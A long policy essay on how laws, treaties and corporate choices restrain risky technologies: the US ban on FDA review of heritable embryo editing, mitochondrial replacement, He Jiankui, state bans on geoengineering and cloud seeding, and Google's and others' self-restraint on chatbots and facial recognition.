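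Congress sided with them in 1996, in a rider named after two Republican representatives, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. The rider, which Kearl reprints in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, denies federal money for creating embryos for research, and for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. It gives an embryo in a dish the same protection from researchers as a fetus, which reflects the moral view behind the amendment.

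The 1996 amendment has affected research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists did not isolate until 1998. In August 2010 a federal judge stopped federal funding for all research on these cells, and many projects then depended on how courts interpreted the amendment, according to Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future*. An appeals court suspended the order in September, and the government eventually won the case.

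Dickey-Wicker restricts federal funding but leaves the research itself legal. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* explains that some states have their own restrictions, but in others scientists can work on embryos with private funds. Egli's team could therefore edit embryos in New York as long as it used no federal money.

The amendment has little to do with the dangers of heritable editing. It bars federal grants for experiments in which a scientist edits an embryo in a dish and then discards it, even though these leave no descendants who could inherit a mistake. Such experiments are also needed to find out whether editing is safe. By withholding public money, Congress left more of this safety research to private donors and to companies that hope to sell the procedure.

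### The rider of 2015

In April 2015, Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, responded that NIH would not fund such work. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* lists his three reasons: the Dickey-Wicker amendment, the FDA's authority over trials, and a 1985 statement that a federal advisory committee would not consider proposals to alter the germline. But a private company could have asked the FDA for permission to start a trial.

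The FDA had claimed that authority in 2001. Some fertility clinics had been injecting material from young women's eggs into the eggs of older women, and the agency announced that it regulated any manipulation of embryos that might affect the germline. Clinics then needed an investigational new drug application, which a sponsor files before testing an unapproved product on people. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences*, which is hostile to the agency, says the requirement immediately made the research unaffordable for IVF centers.

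An application of this kind normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that a June 2015 House spending bill would stop the FDA from spending money to evaluate products that involve heritable changes to embryos. A ban on evaluation alone could have backfired by letting a trial start by default while officials were forbidden to review it.

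The rider now in force, which the U.S. Congress passed for fiscal year 2026, closes this gap. It bars the FDA from acknowledging an application for research that intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as not received, so the 30 days never begin.

Opponents of abortion saw the rider as their own achievement. Robert Aderholt, a Republican representative from Alabama, proposed it. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, published by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, describes it as the only new pro-life item in that year's spending bill.

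However, the rider saves few embryos. A company can use private money to edit and discard as many as it likes, but it cannot let one develop into a child. Somebody who cared only about the destruction of embryos would have gained little from this, so at least some supporters were probably also worried about altering future people. The rider also covers much more of the danger than Dickey-Wicker does, because errors can pass to descendants only if an edited embryo becomes a person.

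The focus on embryos leaves a gap. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Lab Manager that no federal statute or rider governs the editing of eggs and sperm. The 2015 rider would probably still block a trial that used edited sperm, since it covers embryos created with a heritable change. But scientists could develop much of the technique in sperm without destroying any embryos.

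### Why Congress keeps renewing it

The rider came closest to lapsing in 2019. That May, a few months after Democrats took control of the House, a subcommittee left it out of its draft spending bill. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, publicly objected for reasons that did not depend on abortion. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, Darnovsky (2019) argued that the rider had brought the United States closer to the policy of most other developed countries and offered some reassurance after a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies the previous autumn. The full committee restored the rider by voice vote in June, according to Advisory Board (2019).

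By then the rider had support from two groups that disagreed about abortion. Under Yandle's theory of durable regulation, some business should profit from the rule, but none is obvious here. The rider probably lasts because a legislator who led an effort to remove it would risk a campaign advertisement about designer babies, while the families who might benefit are few and scattered. The voice vote also meant that no member had to go on record.

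Budget procedure can also help the rider survive without a separate vote. When Congress fails to finish its spending bills, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's funding and generally its conditions. The resolution in force in early December 2026 expires on December 11, and the White House has prepared for another that would last until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

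The House also included the rider in the fiscal year 2027 bill it passed in June (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The incoming Democratic majorities could try to remove it. But spending bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president (Akin, *The Midterms Reset the FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Democrats also have other priorities in those negotiations, and their own committee chose to keep the rider in 2019.

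### Mitochondrial replacement

The rider has most clearly harmed families with mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe illness or early death. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. An ordinary donated egg would also avoid the disease, but the child would then have no genetic link to the mother.

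In February 2016 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded after a two-year study that cautious human trials of mitochondrial replacement could be ethical. The FDA answered that the new spending law prevented it from considering them. The institute had judged the procedure to be different in kind from editing a person's main DNA, but had also called it a "heritable genetic modification", the phrase used in the rider. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* calls this choice of words a significant oversight.

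A narrower trial might have avoided the problem. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so changes to a male embryo's mitochondria are not heritable in practice. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* says that American advisers favored starting with male embryos for this reason. It also warns that this precaution could do harm, because a mismatch between the donor's mitochondria and the parents' DNA may affect males more severely.

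Congress blocked mitochondrial replacement at least partly on purpose. The House bill of June 2015 would have ordered the FDA to have a committee that included religious experts review the Institute of Medicine's forthcoming study of embryos with three genetic parents. So at least some of the bill's drafters knew about the procedure and wanted to slow it down.

Britain legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015 and requires a license for its use. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children whose mothers were at high risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. Eight children are too few to establish long-term safety, but the British system lets doctors follow them and publish what they find. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* names Australia as the only other country that expressly authorizes the procedure.

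An American case shows how much less anyone learns when work moves to avoid regulation. John Zhang's team at a New York fertility clinic treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* reports that the team carried out the mitochondrial replacement in New York, shipped the embryos to its branch in Guadalajara, Mexico, and transferred one there. The mother returned to New York to give birth. An ethics board in Mexico had approved the method, but none in the United States had approved the New York work. The boy was healthy at seven months, and his parents have since declined further tests unless they would benefit him medically.

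The FDA's earlier demand for an application is a better explanation for the trip to Mexico than the rider, which is often treated as the cause. The boy was born in April 2016, so the pregnancy must have begun in 2015, before the rider passed that December.

### China and He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already reliably prevent a father from infecting his child. The girls therefore bore the risks of an untested procedure for very little benefit.

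China had no dispute over abortion comparable to the American one. It allowed laboratory research on embryos. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade clinics to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, but carried no criminal penalty. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising He Jiankui's announcement as a breakthrough, then deleted it as scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment.

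A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court also fined him three million yuan and found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practiced medicine without a license to gain fame and profit.

Concern for China's reputation explains the timing of the government's response better than concern for safety does. The government had left its safety rule without serious penalties for fifteen years, and it acted against He Jiankui only after an international scandal. Blaming one man's ambition also drew attention away from the officials and hospitals that had failed to stop him. But a government that cared only about appearances could have stopped after punishing him. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. That law also applies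 to scientists who don't publicize their work. It was good publicity too. Because the trial was closed and the leadership's discussions are secret, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

The two motives supported the same rule because China's reputation suffered when the risk to the children angered foreign scientists. Concern for reputation would be a weaker safeguard if an experiment stayed secret, or if other countries began to admire embryo editing and China feared falling behind.

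For now, few governments want to be the first to allow heritable editing. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws prohibit it, which fits Grace's remark that countries often refrain from the same thing without explicit coordination. China and the United States reached almost the same limit, although their politics had little in common. Both allow laboratory research but block pregnancies with edited embryos.

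### The new companies

Several American companies have started work on embryo editing since 2025. Undark names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which Harrington co-founded. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

Origin works in New York on embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools can correct the mutations. This is legal because the funding is private and nobody becomes pregnant. The couple with the cancer mutation gave the company three embryos and also invested in it. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the rider.

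Other companies may go abroad instead. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article relaying reports from the Wall Street Journal and the Independent, says that Preventive has $30 million in funding and has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Harrington says that Preventive does not currently plan to start pregnancies and would publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering trials.

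Both companies say they want to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts this and thinks such firms are really in the business of improving babies. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents discussed human genetic engineering, and Undark found clear interest there in making people smarter and stronger.

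R. Alta Charo, a retired law professor who advises governments and companies, fears "genome-editing tourism", in which patients travel to unregulated clinics. The rider can do little to stop a clinic in another country. Zhang's patients showed that a family will travel abroad to have a child, and editing requires much less equipment than a nuclear reactor or a large computing center.

### How much the rider adds

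If Congress dropped the rider, a company would still need the FDA's permission to start a trial, and the agency would almost certainly refuse. Egli himself calls clinical use premature in his paper. Most scientists agree, and a doctor who ignored them would risk being compared with He Jiankui. Tie had a personal relationship with He after his release from prison, and she now stresses that he has no part in Origin.

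The history of the companies also suggests that scientific caution and stigma were the main restraints on embryo editing. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing toward the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. The rider was in force before and after they appeared, so it cannot explain their earlier absence or their arrival. Better editing tools and willing investors are more likely causes of the change.

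The rider matters more when experts come to favor a procedure. That has happened once, with mitochondrial replacement, and the rider stopped American trials that the government's advisers had been ready to allow. If base editing becomes much safer, the FDA will be unable to weigh the evidence or even tell a company what evidence to provide. Supporters of the rider may welcome this, since an agency that judges only medical safety and benefit would have little reason to consider inequality or the selection of traits. Other obstacles have weakened. The federal advisory committee that Collins cited in 2015 closed in 2019, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* found that no public body had taken over its review of proposals.

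Foreign competition could pressure Congress to reconsider its ban. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's center for biological products, said in Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* that the United States might have to revisit the ban if other countries allowed the practice. Mitochondrial replacement gives some reason to doubt this, because Congress has kept the ban even though Britain has allowed the procedure for eleven years.

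## Bans on altering the weather and the climate

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, means cooling the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. No government uses it yet. Opponents have often stopped scientists from gathering evidence about it, whereas the rider on embryo editing stops American regulators from weighing evidence. The restrictions on solar geoengineering come from environmental treaties written for other purposes, from opposition to outdoor experiments, and since 2024 from American state laws that owe much to a false belief about aircraft trails.

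### Methods, costs and dangers

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the method that attracts the most attention. Aircraft or balloons would release fine reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) puts the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo at about 0.5°C for roughly two years. Marine cloud brightening, a more regional method, would spray fine sea salt to whiten low clouds.

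Cloud seeding is much older than solar geoengineering and smaller in scale. Operators release silver iodide into individual clouds to get more rain or snow, and the effect is local and brief. Many state bills cover both practices with the same wording.

AI Impacts estimated that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Both figures are rough, and the benefit depends on side effects that nobody can yet put a dollar value on. But if the cost estimate is roughly right, many governments could pay for geoengineering on their own, since even $10 billion is only about half a percent of what the world spends on defense.

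This low cost is also a danger, because a single country could afford to change the weather of others without their consent. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, describes a study by Trish Lavery of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Lavery points out that temperatures could fall within months, but the effects might be uneven, and the consequences for rainfall and farming are uncertain. A country that suffered a drought after its neighbor began spraying would probably blame the spraying, and scientists might be unable to tell whether the spraying was the cause.

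Stopping a program could be as dangerous as starting one. The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so somebody has to keep replacing them while greenhouse gases continue to build up. If a program had offset 1°C of warming for decades and then ended because of a war or a financial collapse, most of that warming could arrive within a few years. This termination shock, as researchers call it, would leave farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt than gradual warming does.

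### Treaties on dumping and biodiversity

A 1977 convention bans military and other hostile uses of weather and climate modification. The first international restrictions on peaceful geoengineering came three decades later, under the London Convention and its successor, the London Protocol, which control the dumping of waste from ships. In 2008 their members applied these treaties to ocean fertilization, the adding of iron or other nutrients to the water so that more plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Fertilization is also a form of geoengineering, though it removes carbon instead of reflecting sunlight.

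The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect species and ecosystems, took up the subject in the same year and widened its guidance in 2010. The table gives the operative wording of the main decisions. Its sources are IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a page of the United Nations shipping agency; Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025); the convention's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*; and a briefing by ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering.

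| Decision | What it covers | Operative words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping treaties, 2008 | Ocean fertilization, except legitimate research | "should not be allowed" | A resolution, not binding |
| Biodiversity convention, 2008 | Ocean fertilization, until there is an adequate scientific basis | "requests Parties and urges other Governments" | Not binding |
| Biodiversity convention, 2010 | All climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | "invites" governments "to consider the guidance" | Not binding |
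| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Activities listed in an annex | Parties "shall not allow" them without a permit | Binding once in force |

The 2013 amendment is the only one of the four written as a legal command. The text that Columbia Law School quotes applies only to activities listed in the annex, and ocean fertilization is the only one listed so far. Governments may issue permits for research on ocean fertilization but not for its use. The IMO's summary describes the amendment more broadly, as a prohibition on all marine geoengineering with some exceptions.

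The amendment also hasn't taken effect. The protocol had 55 parties in 2024, according to the IMO, and too few of them had accepted the change. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* records that members were still being reminded to accept it a year later. In the meantime, the older resolutions continue to apply.

The language of the 2010 biodiversity decision is much weaker than a moratorium, though campaigners and journalists often call it one, and governments have done little to carry it out. In 2012 the Convention on Biological Diversity's members acknowledged that the world lacked effective controls on geoengineering and had "no common understanding" of where to put them. They invited countries to report what measures they had taken, but very few did, according to a later decision reproduced by InforMEA. In 2024 the members reaffirmed the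 2010 decision and urged governments to implement it. The United States has never joined the convention.

None of these four decisions legally forbids a government or company from spraying particles into the stratosphere. The dumping treaties cover only what people put in the sea, and the biodiversity guidance is only advice. That advice may still influence scientists and funders who care about international opinion, but they are the least likely to deploy the technology recklessly.

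### Experiments that opponents stopped

For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold. Most of what scientists have learned since then comes from computer models, because outdoor experiments met resistance that modeling did not.

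The best-known case is SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, which a Harvard team designed to release a little calcium carbonate dust from a balloon and measure what happened to it. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing dust. Opponents included the Indigenous Saami people. Marcus writes in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Saami argued the plan violated their philosophy toward the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. The team called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

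That same year, researchers from the University of Washington tried to study marine cloud brightening by spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay. Residents complained that nobody had consulted them, and the city council voted unanimously against the experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* blames the researchers for not telling the public or local leaders well in advance, and argues that the council objected to the secrecy rather than the idea. The federation supports such research, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but the residents' complaints fit it.

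The federation also cites a count by SRM360, a nonprofit that follows the field, of 14 outdoor experiments that scientists have carried out, canceled or planned for 2008 to 2028. Only three are complete, and some of the others are still to come.

Neither dispute was about the physical risk of the experiment. Hester and Segall say that a few pounds of particles would endanger nobody. The Alameda decision is a fairly clear incidental restriction, since the council was defending its right to know what happened in its city. The Saami objected partly to where the research might lead, so their opposition to SCoPEx was closer to a deliberate attempt to restrain a dangerous technology.

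Open experiments are easy to stop because their organizers announce them, need a particular site and care about their university's reputation. The council or landlord that controls the site can block the experiment.

### Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana

American legislators entered the dispute for a different reason. Aircraft leave white trails when water vapor in their exhaust freezes, but some people believe that these "chemtrails" contain chemicals that the government sprays on purpose. Hester and Segall put the share of Americans who believe this at about 10%. Anti-vaccination organizations helped coordinate the campaign for state bans.

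The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) was the first ban to pass. Its preamble asserts that the federal government, or others acting for it, may conduct experiments by dispersing chemicals over the state. It also says that the risks of large-scale geoengineering are not well understood, which is true and a reasonable ground for caution. The law prohibits the intentional release of substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight".

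The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 56* (2025) and the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) copied most of this wording and added "climate" to the list. They differ mainly in enforcement.

| | Tennessee | Florida | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the act itself | None | Felony, with fines of up to $100,000; for aircraft operators, up to $5,000 and five years in prison | None |
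| Exemptions | None | None | Firefighting and crop spraying below 1,000 feet |
| Reporting | None | Monthly reports from public airports on suitably equipped aircraft; a form for the public | Reports from the public, which the state publishes |
| Earlier licensing law for weather modification | Not affected | Repealed | Repealed |

The Latin Times reported that Representative Coates, who co-wrote Louisiana's bill, claimed to have seen documents from at least nine federal agencies but named none of them. Legislators dropped the bill's penalties before passing the bill. In Tennessee, the state house voted in 2025 to make violations a misdemeanor, but the bill did not pass the senate.

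The phrase "express purpose" limits all three laws to people who are trying to change the weather or climate. The laws don't cover an airline whose planes leave trails or a power plant whose sulfur happens to reflect sunlight. They therefore do nothing about the trails that worried their supporters, unless a prosecutor could prove that someone was spraying to change the weather or climate.

The three states' laws apply only to releases into the atmosphere, so a scientist in Florida can still run a climate model or test particles in a sealed chamber. Opponents sometimes exaggerate the laws' effect on science, as the federation does when it says that the three states have banned research. Hester and Segall warn that a ban might reach a graduate student at a computer, a warning that fits some of the looser bills that failed better than the laws that passed. But none of the three laws exempts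 outdoor research, however small the release, and the risk of a felony conviction in Florida would discourage almost any university.

The laws have had little activity to stop. Hester and Segall found no documented violations in Florida, where the state had received no applications for weather modification in 68 years. The state attorney general, James Uthmeier, nevertheless announced that enforcement had begun. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban* reports that airports posted notices against aircraft carrying weather modification equipment. Florida also abolished a state duty to study weather modification.

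A state is also too small for this purpose. Winds carry stratospheric particles around the world, so a ban in Tennessee does not protect its residents from a release over Mexico or the Atlantic. Tom Kelly, a Republican legislator in Wyoming, told his colleagues that for such a small state, taking on global geoengineering was "a whole lot of work and effort for us with minimal results".

### Cloud seeding and the bills of 2026

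In practice, the bans have burdened cloud seeding most, although it carries none of the global dangers. All three laws prohibit it because rain and snow count as weather. As of 2024, nine states were spending or planning to spend a total of at least $20 million on seeding. Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming run seeding programs and have also considered bans.

In 2025 Wyoming's legislators rejected bills inspired by chemtrails, but ended cloud seeding from aircraft and state funding for seeding from the ground. Other states on the Colorado River now pay most of the cost of ground seeding. Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) reports that successful seeding increases a storm's snowfall by about 10%, which matters in a region short of water. A broader ban on geoengineering came back in February 2026 and failed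 by 38 votes to 24.

Most other attempts have failed too. Hester and Segall counted 133 bills in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) lists 37 states, and its tracker includes bills that would only require disclosure. According to the federation, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the 2026 sessions, and one became law. In August, it still counted only three states with outright bans.

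The campaign has also moved to Washington. In February, Representative Greg Steube of Florida introduced a bill that would punish weather modification anywhere in the country with up to five years in prison (reproduced in Roguski, *H.R. 7452*). The bill has not become law. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes how a group called the GeoFight is using lawsuits, donations and social media to influence Republicans.

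Existing federal law places few limits on altering the weather. Since 1972, anyone who modifies the weather has had to file a report with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which cannot refuse permission. Government auditors estimated in February 2026 that 78% of initial reports contained an error. Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, calls geoengineering a "terrible idea" and thinks a large release might violate the Clean Air Act, but in The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* he was much less sure that the act covers a balloon carrying a little sulfur dioxide.

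### Companies and governments that remain free

Zeldin was referring to Make Sunsets, an American company that releases sulfur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. The company has been more of a provocation than a climate program. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that it has 13 months of cash left.

Stardust Solutions, based near Tel Aviv, is better funded. It has raised $75 million since 2023 to develop its own reflective particles and the means to spread them from aircraft, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It hopes to sell the system to governments. Two of its three founders had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that Stardust planned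 its first outdoor tests for as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, who studies geoengineering at Cornell University, thinks the company is moving far too quickly and has not been open about its materials.

The restrictions removed some of the university teams that would have published their results, and left Stardust, a company that can raise money privately, keep its particles secret and choose where to test. This was more filtering than displacement, because Stardust's founders did not come from SCoPEx, and no evidence suggests that they would have stayed out of the field if Harvard's balloon had flown.

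Governments are also free to act. Australian researchers have sprayed salt over the Great Barrier Reef to test whether brighter clouds could protect the coral. In the United States, some policy advocates argue that the country cannot leave control of the climate to its rivals. According to Kelkar, they use the phrase "weather sovereignty". Supporters of the state bans also appeal to sovereignty, so a voter who wants to keep foreigners from altering American weather could support either a ban or a national program.

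Bans do not explain why no country has deployed the technology so far. AI Impacts suggests that governments have little reason to begin early, because the damage from warming is not yet very great and they can expect results soon after they start. If so, interest will grow as the damage does. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate. One of the organizers told the outlet that the world had "blown past every possible reasonable threshold" for relying on existing plans.

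### Whether to restrain the research

AI Impacts considers the opposition to experiments circular. Opponents say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they opposed even small studies. This lack of evidence would be most harmful in an emergency, when a government might begin spraying after a deadly heat wave with only models to guide it. Other countries would also need field data to work out how the spraying was affecting them.

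Hundreds of scientists have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls on governments to stop funding the development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. The last two measures would restrain companies as well as universities. The agreement's supporters fear that research will make deployment more likely.

Research gives some people a stake in the result. Stardust's investors, for example, will lose their money if governments decide that cooling the planet is unwise. Research also removes practical obstacles. Yanai Yedvab, the company's chief founder, told Marcus that governments might find in a decade that they need the technology, and that the engineering should be complete by then. Critics fear this readiness, because a government with tested aircraft and particles could go ahead in months.

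The prospect of a cheap remedy might also weaken the case for cutting emissions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists this as an open question. Small experiments can't answer the most important questions. A balloon experiment can show whether particles clump together, but only years of large-scale spraying, which would already amount to deployment, would show how they affect the monsoon.

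This last point is the strongest, since it weakens the promise that research will establish safety in advance. But small studies could still reveal that a particle damages the ozone layer or falls out of the air too soon, and such findings would help opponents. The record since 2006 also suggests that research doesn't lead quickly to use, because the number of papers has grown but no government has sprayed anything to cool the planet in those twenty years. Modeling may be a poor guide to the effects of other kinds of research, though, because it creates no aircraft and few investors.

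The disagreement depends largely on whether everyone would have to comply. If governments could enforce the non-use agreement worldwide, it might be worth giving up some knowledge to avoid termination shock and unilateral spraying. But existing restrictions mostly bind researchers who ask permission, so they prevent useful research while much of the risk remains.

Some local governments are trying permits instead. On October 20, 2026, Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, began requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and seek permission, or pay a fine. A company had surprised residents by testing cloud seeding there that summer. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Craig Segall, who co-wrote the case against blanket bans, praises the ordinance as the first of its kind in the world.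 However, Florida and Louisiana had licensed weather modification until they repealed those laws in 2025. Segall concedes that the ordinance may need a more explicit standard for deciding which projects to allow. Without one, officials could still refuse every application.

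## Companies that held AI products back to protect their reputations

Some companies have restricted their own AI products when no law required it. From 2020 to 2022 Google withheld chatbots that it feared would harm its reputation. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of their facial recognition software. A company can impose or drop such restrictions in a day because it doesn't need a vote or court ruling.

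### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena. Human raters scored its replies on whether they made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who helped create a chatbot at Google, wanted to let the public try it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. Shazeer and the seven others who wrote the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, all eventually left Google.

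Google demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but again did not make it generally available. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that the engineer Blake Lemoine declared LaMDA sentient in June 2022 and that Google fired him in July.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a company meeting that December, Google employees asked whether they had missed an opportunity. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reports that Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that the company worried about answers that sounded legitimate but were badly wrong.

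The explanation is plausible, because people use Google to look up facts. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait, and neither reason was related to catastrophic risk. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that just answers the question leaves less room for them.

### The reversal

Google's caution lasted only a few more weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that managers had declared a "code red", and in January that an internal presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google announced a chatbot named Bard on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public 43 days later, on March 21.

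The embarrassment that executives had feared came when an advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google went ahead with Bard anyway. By early March the head of Bard was reassuring employees that it was a "collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. If Bard was not search, people could forgive it more mistakes. In 2024, after Google's AI summaries had recommended putting glue on pizza, the head of search told staff that occasional problems would not hold back new features, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

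Google still cared about its reputation in 2023, but caution was now hurting that reputation with investors and recruits by making the company look slow. When a company holds a product back to protect its reputation, its restraint depends on what rivals are doing and is weakest just after a rival has succeeded.

Google kept developing the technology while it withheld its chatbots. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model about 200 times the size of Meena, and it continued to publish research that its competitors could use. Google's caution may still have slowed the industry. Investment and competition in chatbots grew rapidly after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted one, and a popular Google chatbot in 2020 or 2021 might have started that race earlier. The public might also have found Meena dull or offensive and lost interest. Either way, the delay ended when a company with less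 to lose released a good enough product.

### Facial recognition after George Floyd's murder

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020. During the protests that followed, three large companies limited police use of facial recognition within four days of one another.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering, developing or researching general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government system that includes matching faces, and said this was not general-purpose |
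| Amazon | To bar police from using its Rekognition software for one year | In May 2021 it extended the halt with no end date; in 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition |
| Microsoft | Not to sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it | In 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

None of the three companies formally withdrew its promise, but the wording allowed exceptions. Amazon said its halt covered only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, so it could supply the FBI with software that searches images for other things. IBM's promise was the broadest because only it included research, but its scope depended on the meaning of "general-purpose".

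The protests explain the timing much better than the research does, because evidence against the technology had been available since 2018. That year, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Civil rights groups had also been asking Amazon since 2018 to stop selling Rekognition to police.

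The halts probably had little effect on policing, because the three companies were not the main suppliers of facial recognition software to police. Microsoft said it had not been selling the software to US police departments. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because of a false match from a system sold by DataWorks Plus, a specialist firm, which used software from NEC and Rank One Computing. DataWorks Plus, NEC and Rank One all stayed in the market.

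The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police had the least to gain from keeping those customers and the most to lose. Clearview AI, a startup that had copied billions of photographs from social media without permission, sold mainly to police and had no household brand to protect, so criticism that could hurt Amazon's other businesses did it much less damage. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

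### Why companies abandon AI systems

These two episodes are well known because they involved famous companies. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied the reasons behind less famous decisions to abandon an AI system or never build it. They reviewed about 160 academic, industry and press sources, sorted the reasons into six categories, and then looked for them in two sets of real cases.

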